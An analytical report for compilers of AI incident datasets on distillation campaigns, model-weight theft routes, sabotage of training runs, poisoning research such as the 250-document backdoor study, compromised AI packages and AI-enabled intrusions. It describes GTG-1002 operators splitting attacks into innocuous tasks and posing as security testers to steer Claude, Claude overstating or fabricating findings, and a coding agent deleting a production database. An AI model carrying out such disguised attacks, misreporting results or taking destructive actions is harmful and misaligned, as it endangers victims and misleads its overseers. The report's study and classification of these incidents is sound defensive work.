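NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, is much more specific. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as Anthropic's original three. The three US agencies allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also say that DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of getting this data.

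Some of the advisory's dates conflict. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, yet the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. DeepSeek did publish later versions of R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but a model released in September can't have supplied data by mid-2025. The error doesn't refute the general accusation, but a database editor should check the advisory's dates before copying them into a record.

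The advisory also mixes different kinds of conduct. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a permissive licence. MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code to write and check its own software, which is the product's intended use, although Anthropic doesn't offer it in China. A dataset compiler who recorded everything in the advisory as model theft would include both cases.

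It isn't clear how independent the government's account is of the companies'. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same logs, though they may also have their own intelligence. Until the agencies publish more, a record should probably list the company reports and the government documents as related sources.

### Theft, breach of contract or competition

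Anthropic argues that the labs used deception to obtain quickly what had cost others far more to develop. It also warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. In its February post, Anthropic accuses the labs of "illicit" extraction and of breaching its terms of service and regional restrictions, but doesn't use the word "theft". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", but that allegation isn't in the post.

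The accused companies have said little in public. CNN asked all three for comment on the February accusations, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) contains no answer from them. Alibaba, which Anthropic accused in a letter in June, hadn't answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published a story about the letter. Most of the available replies come from others. China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

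Tian is right about the technique, and his opponents agree. Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. But his opponents object to distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service. His reply also doesn't address the fake accounts.

Critics also accuse American companies of a double standard. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that these companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles. It also cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used outputs of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. These criticisms are fair, but the Chinese labs may still have broken the terms they accepted. The Thinking Machines example is also not quite the same,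 because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use.

US trade-secret law supports arguments on both sides. Under the federal statute, reverse engineering is a lawful way to discover a secret, and studying a product's answers closely resembles it. But the statute also treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false details may qualify. A court would first have to decide whether the answers contained a secret. It is hard to argue that text a company sells to millions of customers is secret, but somewhat easier to argue that reasoning it deliberately hides from them is.

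On the public evidence, "alleged breach of contract by deception" describes the February cases better than "theft". The contract argument is strongest against a developer that opened accounts itself. It is weaker against one that bought records of other people's conversations with a model, because the buyer may never have accepted the provider's terms. Tom's Hardware reports that some foreign developers have bought such records. If Congress passes a law against model extraction, the legal label for the same conduct may change. A compilation would do better to record the conduct (queries, false accounts, resellers, purchased logs) and put the legal label in a separate field.

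Distillation also differs greatly from copying weights in practice. A developer that distils a model ends up with a different model, which may match the original at coding and fall well short elsewhere. The developer also has to keep querying the original model, so the provider can take countermeasures that would not help against someone who already had the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected accounts, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that providers can quietly switch such accounts to weaker models. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that its safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data.

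Stolen access, as in the 55 cases in the Orca archive, doesn't belong in a count of stolen models, because the thief can no longer use the model once the account's owner changes the password. But a campaign that used stolen accounts to collect training data would involve both stolen access and distillation, so a compiler would need to let a record have two types.

### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model's weights

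As of late 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Several public cases match part of this description. Prosecutors accused Ding of acting for China's benefit, but he took designs rather than weights, and the judge found insufficient evidence of a link to the government. The September advisory describes companies querying models, and says only that the Chinese government probably knew. The people who leaked the LLaMA and Mistral weights had no known connection to a state.

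The New York Times reported another near case in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. A hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and its executives believed the person had no ties to a foreign government.

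The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. A spy agency would have good reason to keep quiet and run the model privately. An owner who did notice might not tell the public, and whether the law requires disclosure depends on the country and the company. Prosecutions would reveal only some thefts, since a court needs an identified suspect within its reach. But claims that states have already stolen frontier weights also need evidence, and a competitor's fast progress isn't enough, since distillation, published research or ordinary skill could explain it.

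### RAND's attack routes

There were too few past thefts of model weights for researchers to learn from them how a thief might take weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, therefore lists 38 possible routes in nine groups, which include stolen passwords, attacks through suppliers, physical entry to buildings, and bribing or threatening staff. It documents the routes with incidents from outside AI. It also assesses how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, and proposes five levels of security to match.

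In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. The US government later linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers went on to break into a much smaller number of them, including government departments. AI companies also install updates from outside suppliers, so a sufficiently capable attacker could plausibly use the same method to reach a company that stores model weights.

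This argument for feasibility is sound as long as the two targets are alike in the ways that matter. They mostly are for attacks through passwords, suppliers and disloyal staff, but one difference is file size. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ding could pass documents through a notes application, but he couldn't have moved a file that large the same way. A company that limits how much data can leave its network may therefore stop a thief who would have succeeded with documents. The thief could quantise the weights first, since a compressed copy like the one that leaked from Mistral is smaller and still works.

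The method cannot show how often attackers use a route against AI companies, because a single well-documented incident is enough to support a route, however often it is used. The incidents are also limited to attacks that victims noticed and investigators published, so routes that leave few traces may look rarer than they are. To estimate a frequency, researchers would need the number of attempts on AI companies over a known period, the number of companies at risk, and some idea of how many attempts went undetected. RAND's feasibility ratings are expert judgements about whether an attacker of a given class could succeed, so multiplying or adding them would not produce a theft rate.

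The list is therefore more useful for threat models than for pricing insurance. The Ding case is now an example of insider theft within the AI industry, but we can't tell from one conviction how many other employees copied files.

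## Sabotage of AI systems

Sabotage of an AI system is deliberate damage, and the intent is the hardest part for a compiler to establish. Logs and surviving files can often show what broke and how, but intent is a fact about the person responsible, and in many attacks nobody knows who that was. Even when investigators identify a suspect, that person may offer an innocent explanation that only private messages or a confession could disprove. Compilers can therefore record intent less often than the date, the system or the damage.

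### Damage as a means to something else

In September 2024 an engineer surnamed Wang deleted 89 terabytes of data belonging to the AI games department of his company in Beijing, including training material and models the department had developed. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that Wang worked in a different department, which had told its staff three times to move their files to a new server cluster because it was giving up the old one. He logged in to the old cluster with his previous password and found none of his department's files. He then tried to list the games department's files. When the system was slow to respond, he ordered it to delete everything in the directory and left work. Maintenance staff stopped the deletion 17 hours later.

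After his arrest, Wang insisted he had thought nobody needed the data. Prosecutors then found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's computers without permission. They concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for it. More than a month after the deletion, Wang messaged the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay his employer 204,000 yuan, and a higher court upheld the judgment. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes the case as Beijing's first criminal prosecution for damaging an AI model, although the offence, damaging a computer information system, covers computers of any kind.

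Wang apparently wanted disk space and had no quarrel with the games department, but his case is still sabotage if the test is whether the person meant to destroy or disable something. That test makes more sense than requiring damage for its own sake, which would exclude many cases with a practical motive. Wang's sabotage was careless, since he may not have known exactly what was in the directory.

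Without the messages, a compiler would have had only Wang's account and might reasonably have recorded the deletion as an accident. DoNews' news brief *北京首例破坏AI模型案宣判*, published after the conviction, still states that Wang deleted the data by mistake, and then gives his prison sentence. According to a notice under it, an AI model wrote the brief. Software that builds incident records from news articles, as the OECD's does, could easily copy the error.

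### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for disrupting the training of AI models. It confirmed the dismissal in October, after rumours spread online. Futurism's *The intern involved maliciously interfered with the model training tasks* quotes the company as saying that he interfered with a research project of its commercial technology team but did not affect formal commercial projects, online services or its large models. The intern was Tian Keyu, a student who has since founded an AI start-up.

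The figures for the damage are unreliable. According to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, messages in several WeChat groups on 18 October claimed that the code had spread to more than 8,000 chips and that losses might exceed tens of millions of US dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) gives the rumoured loss as only "millions of dollars". ByteDance called the figure exaggerated but gave none of its own, as Lv, in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, noted. Two days after ByteDance's statement, the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, stated $10 million in damages as fact, so anyone compiling a dataset from headlines would have copied a number that ByteDance had already rejected.

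In November ByteDance sued Tian in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The claim may be consistent with the company's assurance that its business was unaffected, because wasted computing and staff time on a research project also costs money. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the claims for damages and an apology. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that ByteDance had appealed and that the case was still pending in October 2026. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of his wages plus some of the company's legal costs, in which case the award isn't an estimate of the damage.

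Tian gave his own account in a podcast on 12 October 2026, and several former colleagues responded with a long report. The three versions differ on nearly everything except that he interfered.

| Point | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | Mid-March to 30 July 2024 |
| Conduct | Tampered with code to disrupt a research project | Stopped or froze another intern's program about five times | Altered training code and data so that the faults looked like technical trouble |
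| Motive | Unhappy with how the team shared out resources | Wanted to stop an intern who was shutting down colleagues' programs | Doubt that he was resisting a monopoly on computing power, since the first project hit was small |
| Effect | None on formal projects or online services | Disrupted one person's experiments | Disrupted two projects and cost staff months of debugging |

The former colleagues offer more evidence than Tian does. On 30 July 2024, they say, a team member found altered code in a standard software library on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owners and Tian had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in his personal directory. Three of the former colleagues put their names to the report, and 凤凰网科技 checked that they had plausible links to ByteDance and the projects. But Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026) cautions that the report gives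 only one side and that Tian had not yet responded to its details. Both sides also have something at stake, since Tian had just raised nearly $30 million and the former colleagues use the report to warn investors to check his record.

Reports differ even on Tian's motive. Citing Bloomberg, 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* says he shut down the other intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* says he admitted in a Bloomberg interview that he wanted the computing power for himself. The am730 account passed through several other outlets first, so it deserves less trust, but a compiler who found only that article would record a different motive.

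Z Finance argues that Tian's explanation, that he was standing up for weaker colleagues, doesn't fit the technical evidence. The first project affected used fewer than 100 GPUs (the chips on which developers train models), too few for anyone to accuse it of taking too much of the team's supply. The faults also left GPUs idle instead of releasing them. This is a good objection if the former colleagues have described the faults correctly, but Tian says the team's system reclaimed the GPUs once he had stopped a program. Z Finance doesn't rule out a selfish motive, and says that Tian became anxious about resources when ByteDance gave another project priority for new GPUs.

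Tian also says that the other intern did the same thing to colleagues. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him conceding that the other intern had administrator rights and acted more openly. The logs of the two cases might look alike, since each shows one user ending another's program. Telling sabotage from ordinary management of a shared cluster would require knowing who had authority to stop which programs, and why they stopped them.

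The ByteDance case belongs under sabotage even by Tian's account, because he admits deliberately disabling someone else's training. The scale of the sabotage is still unresolved. A careful record would list the admitted interference as confirmed, the months-long campaign as alleged and the motive as disputed. It should also avoid describing the target as a language model. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) refers to infrastructure for training large language models, but the former colleagues name two projects that generated images and video.

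### Vandalism by users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, and took it offline within a day. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, a copy of the record in MITRE's ATLAS, describes a coordinated attack in which users tweeted abuse at Tay until it produced similar language. ATLAS classes the case as an incident and lists the attackers as "4chan Users". Tay also repeated phrases on request, so some of its offensive tweets aren't evidence that anyone changed what it had learned.

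Thousands of people saw Tay's tweets, so the effect is clear. The aim is less clear because "4chan Users" describes a crowd of anonymous people who may not have shared a purpose. Some may have wanted to embarrass Microsoft, and others may just have found it funny. Vandalism is a better label than sabotage because the users spoiled a public product through the same chat function everyone else used, and the fun depended on people noticing. A dataset without a vandalism category could list Tay under sabotage and mark the aim as uncertain.

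The word "poisoning" in ATLAS's title for the Tay case describes a method and doesn't establish intent. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* defines the technique as modifying a model's training data, or the labels on that data, to plant weaknesses that "may not be easily detectable", but Tay's abuse was obvious within hours.

The aim is even less clear in ATLAS's other well-known poisoning incident. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to turn one file into many variants and had submitted them to the malware-sharing site VirusTotal. According to the copy on PromptRiskDB, some variants didn't even run, but security tools still classified them as the same ransomware. The files are good evidence that the submissions were deliberate, but they don't establish whether the sender wanted to corrupt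 the data from which malware detectors learn, test those detectors or play a prank.

### Compromised AI software

Attackers who tamper with AI software often want other things stored on the same computer. LiteLLM lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface, so a server running it tends to hold passwords and API keys, the codes that give software access to a paid service. The *AI Security Incident Tracker*, kept by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026. In the one reported in March, malicious code collected cloud credentials and other secrets. In October, attackers used credentials stolen from maintainers to publish a doctored version, which probably took keys and passwords from the machines that ran it.

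The attack on PyTorch Lightning, a model-training toolkit downloaded more than 3 million times a month, followed the same pattern. On 30 April 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that they included disguised credential-harvesting code that ran when a program loaded the toolkit, and that maintainers contained the attack within 42 minutes of its first detection. That figure excludes any time the malicious versions were available before detection.

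In these cases the malware is fairly good evidence of the attacker's aim. A program that searches for passwords and sends them to a stranger has few innocent explanations, even when the attacker is unidentified. The effect is harder to establish, because download figures don't show how many computers ran the malicious code or how many of the stolen keys the thieves used.

Both attacks belong under credential theft through AI software rather than sabotage. The attackers damaged the packages' integrity, but the theft depended on the software working well enough for people to install and run it. The October attack on LiteLLM could still turn into sabotage, because the malware also installed tools for running further commands on victims' machines. An attacker could later use those tools to alter a model or delete its training data. If that happened, the dataset's compiler should add the damage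 to the existing record or link a second record to it. Calling the break-in sabotage from the start would assume an intention that nobody has shown.

Accidents can cause the same damage as sabotage without any hostile intent. According to PointGuard AI, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and all its backups in nine seconds in April 2026. The loss resembles Wang's deletion, but nobody seems to have intended it.

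### Why sabotage may go unnoticed

Sabotage can often pass for an ordinary failure, whereas copying a file may leave a record of the transfer and extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid. Large training runs regularly fail because of faulty chips, network trouble, bad data or poor settings, and a few malfunctioning machines among hundreds can ruin a run. Tian's former colleagues at ByteDance say they worked in shifts from May to July 2024, checking logs and repeating runs on different machines. Even when a run recovered, they couldn't tell whether they had fixed anything. They also say that Tian attended the debugging meetings, so he would have known what they planned to check next. They say they found the altered code by chance. If they had missed it, the project's problems might have been recorded as hardware faults and never come to the attention of anyone compiling an incident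 dataset.

Altered training data can be even harder to notice. An attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Since the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. Researchers once believed poisoning a large model would require controlling a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as datasets grow.

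*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

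The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training for every size of model. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were no better protected than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

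The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up 0.00016% of its data. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, the attack would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with other behaviours and at a later stage of training. When they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to answer harmful requests when a request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success.

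These results make undetected poisoning more plausible, since a few hundred documents are easy to overlook among billions. They don't show that anyone has done it to a commercial model. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the backdoors were simple. In the German experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The study also doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model worse in general, which would be closer to the damage the ByteDance colleagues describe.

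ATLAS's cases fit the idea that compilers mainly hear about conspicuous poisoning. Tay and VirusTotal, which it lists as incidents, both drew attention quickly. Two quieter attacks are exercises by researchers. In one, PoisonGPT, they uploaded an altered language model to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original's. According to the copy on PromptRiskDB, the altered model was as effective as the original, and Hugging Face removed it only after the researchers disclosed the change. In the other, which PromptRiskDB lists as a "split-view" attack, the attacker changes web pages after a dataset's makers have checked them but before developers download them. But these are only a handful of cases that MITRE chose to illustrate techniques, so they can't show how many real attacks went unnoticed.

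### Theft may simply pay better

Sabotage may also be rare in the records because it seldom happens. A criminal can sell a stolen key or use it immediately. PointGuard AI reports that in October 2026 thieves stole keys for AI providers from users of the coding service OpenCode Console and ran up overnight charges of more than $1,000 on some accounts. Someone who secretly ruins a competitor's training data has nothing to sell, unless they were hired to do it. A saboteur could also make money through extortion, but would have to tell the victim about the damage.

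PointGuard AI's tracker seems to support this reading. At least six of its entries from April to October 2026 involve real thefts of keys, tokens or passwords, and none involves a person deliberately damaging a model or its training data. But the tracker omits Wang's conviction, which Chinese-language media reported in August. Theft through software packages is also easier to find, because outsiders can inspect a public package for malicious code, while only ByteDance's staff could examine its training cluster.

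The economic argument is persuasive for criminals who want money, and it probably explains why the attackers who compromised LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning went after credentials. It is much weaker for employees with a grievance or a private project, like those in the two Beijing cases, and for a state or competitor that would gain from a rival's delay. None of them needs to sell anything, and a state or competitor would have good reason to make the damage look like an ordinary failure. The small number of recorded cases is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals do not commonly use sabotage to make money, but poor evidence of how often insiders, competitors and states commit it.

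## Attacks in which people used AI

A record of an AI-enabled attack may cover three separate things: whether the attackers used AI, how much of the attack the AI carried out, and whether the attackers did better than they would have without it. A log of a hacker asking a chatbot to repair a script is good evidence that the hacker used AI. But the hacker may have done the rest of the attack alone, and might have repaired the script in an hour without AI.

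### Proof that attackers used AI

The strongest evidence that someone used AI in an attack is usually provider telemetry, the logs that an AI company keeps of how people use its models. The provider can read the prompts and answers and follow an account for weeks. Anthropic based one study of attackers' methods on 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts (about 560) had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. These accounts can't be counted as attacks, because a user may ask for malware and be banned without ever reaching a victim. The provider also can't see what the same person did by hand or with another company's model, and outsiders can rarely inspect the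 logs.

Investigators sometimes recover prompts from the attackers' side, typically from a badly secured server. These logs contain much of what a provider would see, and several people can check them independently. But they may be incomplete, and somebody could have planted them. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* reports that the malware research group OALABS considered that possibility when a hacker's working folder turned out to include his CV. The group later decided the CV was genuine.

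Some malware queries an AI model while it runs. Analysts with a sample can often read its prompts and see which model it calls, but they may not know whether anyone used it on a victim. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) lists both malware used in attacks and malware that may not have been. PROMPTSTEAL, which the paper attributes to the Russian hacking group APT28, queried the open model Qwen2.5 in a live attack. PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini to rewrite itself every hour, but the known sample was still under development. MalTerminal, which used GPT-4, has appeared only as a proof of concept.

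Code that looks machine-written is weaker evidence of AI use. In April 2024 the security company Proofpoint suspected that a criminal group, TA547, had used a language model because one of its scripts had a grammatical and very specific comment above each part. Few malware authors write such comments, but a careful programmer might, and the group could also have copied the script from elsewhere. This method also fails when attackers delete the comments.

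An attacker's own claim is the weakest evidence that AI was used, since criminals who sell hacking tools or want to frighten victims have a reason to advertise their use of AI. Private conversations are somewhat better evidence. The internal chats of a ransomware gang called The Gentlemen leaked in May 2026, and Sophos, a security company, found signs that the gang's members might be using the Chinese model DeepSeek, "although exactly how is unclear".

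*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 open-source programs that let AI agents carry out attacks, and finds evidence of real attackers using 14 of them.

### How compilers grade the evidence

Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, also built *AI Hacking Incidents*, which gives each attack one of three grades.

| Grade | Evidence required | Attacks on 17 November 2026 |
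|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security company or agency infers the use of AI from traces such as machine-written code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from one secondary source or based on an attacker's claim | 33 |

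Of the 289 attacks, 146 are confirmed, but "confirmed" doesn't mean that a second party has checked the claim. Only 57 attacks have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and the other 31 come solely from incident databases. At least 89 of the confirmed attacks therefore lack a second publisher. Some attacks also share a publisher, including five confirmed ones from a February 2024 joint announcement by OpenAI and Microsoft about five state-linked hacking groups.

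The grade can depend on who speaks publicly about a case. In 2024, fraudsters used cloned voices to impersonate the chief executives of the password company LastPass and the carmaker Ferrari, and employees recognized both attempts as fraud. *AI Hacking Incidents* grades the LastPass case as confirmed and the Ferrari case as suspected. LastPass described its case itself, while the press reports about Ferrari relied on unnamed sources. The employees who took the calls may have been equally certain in both cases that AI was used.

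Miessler built the site over a few weeks, so he and any helpers graded most of the attacks long after they happened. He admits that they missed some attacks and got others wrong. The grades are still useful because they let readers exclude the weaker cases and because the site publishes its criteria.

Mehta and colleagues used a similar scale for FragBench, a collection of test attacks based on reports about 24 campaigns. They observed none of the campaigns themselves, but in 13 of them a provider's telemetry or malware found in use showed that the attackers had used a language model. In another five, a company had inferred the use of AI, or the only evidence was malware that nobody had seen deployed. AI use was unconfirmed in the remaining six. The team recreated each attack as a series of small requests to a model and ran them against simulated targets. A second author compared each recreation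 with the original report.

FragBench draws on what Mehta and colleagues call "24 real-world cyber-incident campaigns", but not all of them are campaigns or involve AI. The 24 include two of Microsoft's aggregate statistics and an underground market for malicious models. They also include ransomware at the Canadian pharmacy chain London Drugs and an attack on the utility Nova Scotia Power, though nobody claims that AI played a part in either. This does little harm to the benchmark, because a test of safeguards needs plausible attacks, and it matters less whether the original attackers used AI. But FragBench is not evidence of 24 AI-enabled attacks.

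The appendix to *FragBench* contains a longer list of 35 reports. It classes AI use as observed in 18, likely in four and plausible but unconfirmed in five, and the other eight have no claim of AI use. The 13 observed campaigns make up 54% of the shorter list, close to the 51% share of confirmed attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents*. The two collections share sources, so neither figure independently supports the other. Both include Anthropic's case of a person with little skill who used Claude to develop ransomware for sale.

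### The claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI

In 2025, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells AI-based software for managing cyber risk, published the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*. The paper examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and reported that attackers who used AI were behind 80.83% of them. In an article for business readers, MIT Sloan shortened this finding to the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI.

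The researchers had classified gangs rather than attacks. If they considered a gang to be a user of AI, they counted all of its attacks towards the 80%, even those that showed no sign of AI. They could therefore have counted hundreds of ordinary break-ins as "AI-driven" because one gang member had asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many ransomware gangs, objected that the paper labelled almost every major gang as an AI user without evidence. He also pointed out that it treated Emotet, a family of malware, as AI-driven. Police first dismantled Emotet's network in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out. Marcus Hutchins, who became known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, ridiculed the paper and its methods.

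MIT Sloan took the paper off its website in autumn 2025, with a notice that it was being revised in response to recent reviews. Michael Siegel, one of the MIT researchers, defended its broader argument that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing and that somebody should measure it. That may well be true, but the paper couldn't have measured this, because its method counted every attack by a labeled gang as AI-driven.

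Even good evidence that a gang uses AI does not justify marking all its attacks as AI-enabled. Investigators now have good evidence that some affiliates of The Gentlemen use AI. Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks with a gang's ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. They work in different ways, so other affiliates of The Gentlemen may not use AI.

### Levels of autonomy

*AI Hacking Incidents* also records how much of each attack the AI ran. In 197 attacks (68%) the AI assisted a human, in 67 it was semi-autonomous, and in 25 it acted on its own. The site groups the last two levels as attacks in which "AI did attack work".

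The "assisted" level covers contributions as different as a cloned voice on a phone call and malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. AI can be important to an attack even when its level of autonomy is low. In the deepfake case at Arup, the fake faces and voices were essential to the fraud, but the AI didn't attack anything by itself.

A single level can also hide differences between stages of an attack. In one AI Incident Database record, an attacker who had broken into the network of Thailand's finance ministry reportedly used an AI agent called Hermes for unattended activity there. The agent may have worked alone at that stage, but a person could have carried out all the earlier ones. To make cases comparable, a dataset's compilers could record who chose the target, who got into the network and which steps needed a person's approval.

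A person may have ordered an attack that an AI agent carries out "on its own". If someone types one sentence, names the targets and leaves the agent to do the rest, the attack is still AI-enabled.

### GTG-1002

GTG-1002's operators built a framework that connected Claude Code to common hacking tools, including network scanners and password crackers. They entered a target, and the framework divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, then assigned them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies testing clients' defences. Their targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

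Claude mapped each target's systems and searched for flaws. In one example from Anthropic's report, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an exploit and, after getting approval, using it to enter the network. A person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also had to approve the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and they made the final decisions about what data to take. For one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

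Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, so most of the attacks seem to have failed. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to check its results. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic found signs that the operators had passed the access they did gain to other teams for longer operations.

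Anthropic based its estimate that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but it doesn't give a formula. In the two timed examples, the operator's share of the working time would be between about 1% and 14%, depending on which ends of the ranges one compares. Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10–20%, so it must have included other work or weighted tasks by something besides time. Any such percentage also understates the importance of brief decisions, such as the operators' choice of targets, which may have taken very little time but determined whom Claude attacked.

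Security researchers criticised the report for lacking technical indicators, such as the IP addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that companies can look for in their own logs. Without them, outsiders couldn't check whether the intrusions had happened as Anthropic described. Others doubted the AI's independence. "Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous", an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database record, quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get far more out of the models than everyone else could. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

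Anthropic's report answers part of the criticism. The company says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations, so some outsiders may have seen details that the public didn't. Published indicators might also have been of limited use, because the attackers relied on open-source tools that legitimate testers also use, and the attackers could have replaced their servers. The report contained enough detail for MITRE's catalogue entry, but a list of techniques doesn't let anyone verify that an intrusion took place.

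The group almost certainly used Claude, since Anthropic had the conversations. The 80–90% figure is less certain because it is one company's estimate from logs that others cannot examine. In 2026, outsiders could watch comparable attacks or read records of them. Those attacks make a high figure more believable, but they don't confirm it because the attackers were different and some used newer models.

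### Chat logs on exposed servers

SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (October 2026) described an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" run by affiliates of two ransomware gangs. The security company found seven servers that the affiliates had left open to the internet. Ahmed's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (2026) reports that the servers contained AI chats, stolen credentials and 46 builds of the programs that encrypt victims' files. The chats are unlikely to have an innocent explanation, because they were found with the stolen credentials and encryption programs. The number of messages is a poor measure of the number of attacks, though, because an agent can exchange hundreds of messages during one task.

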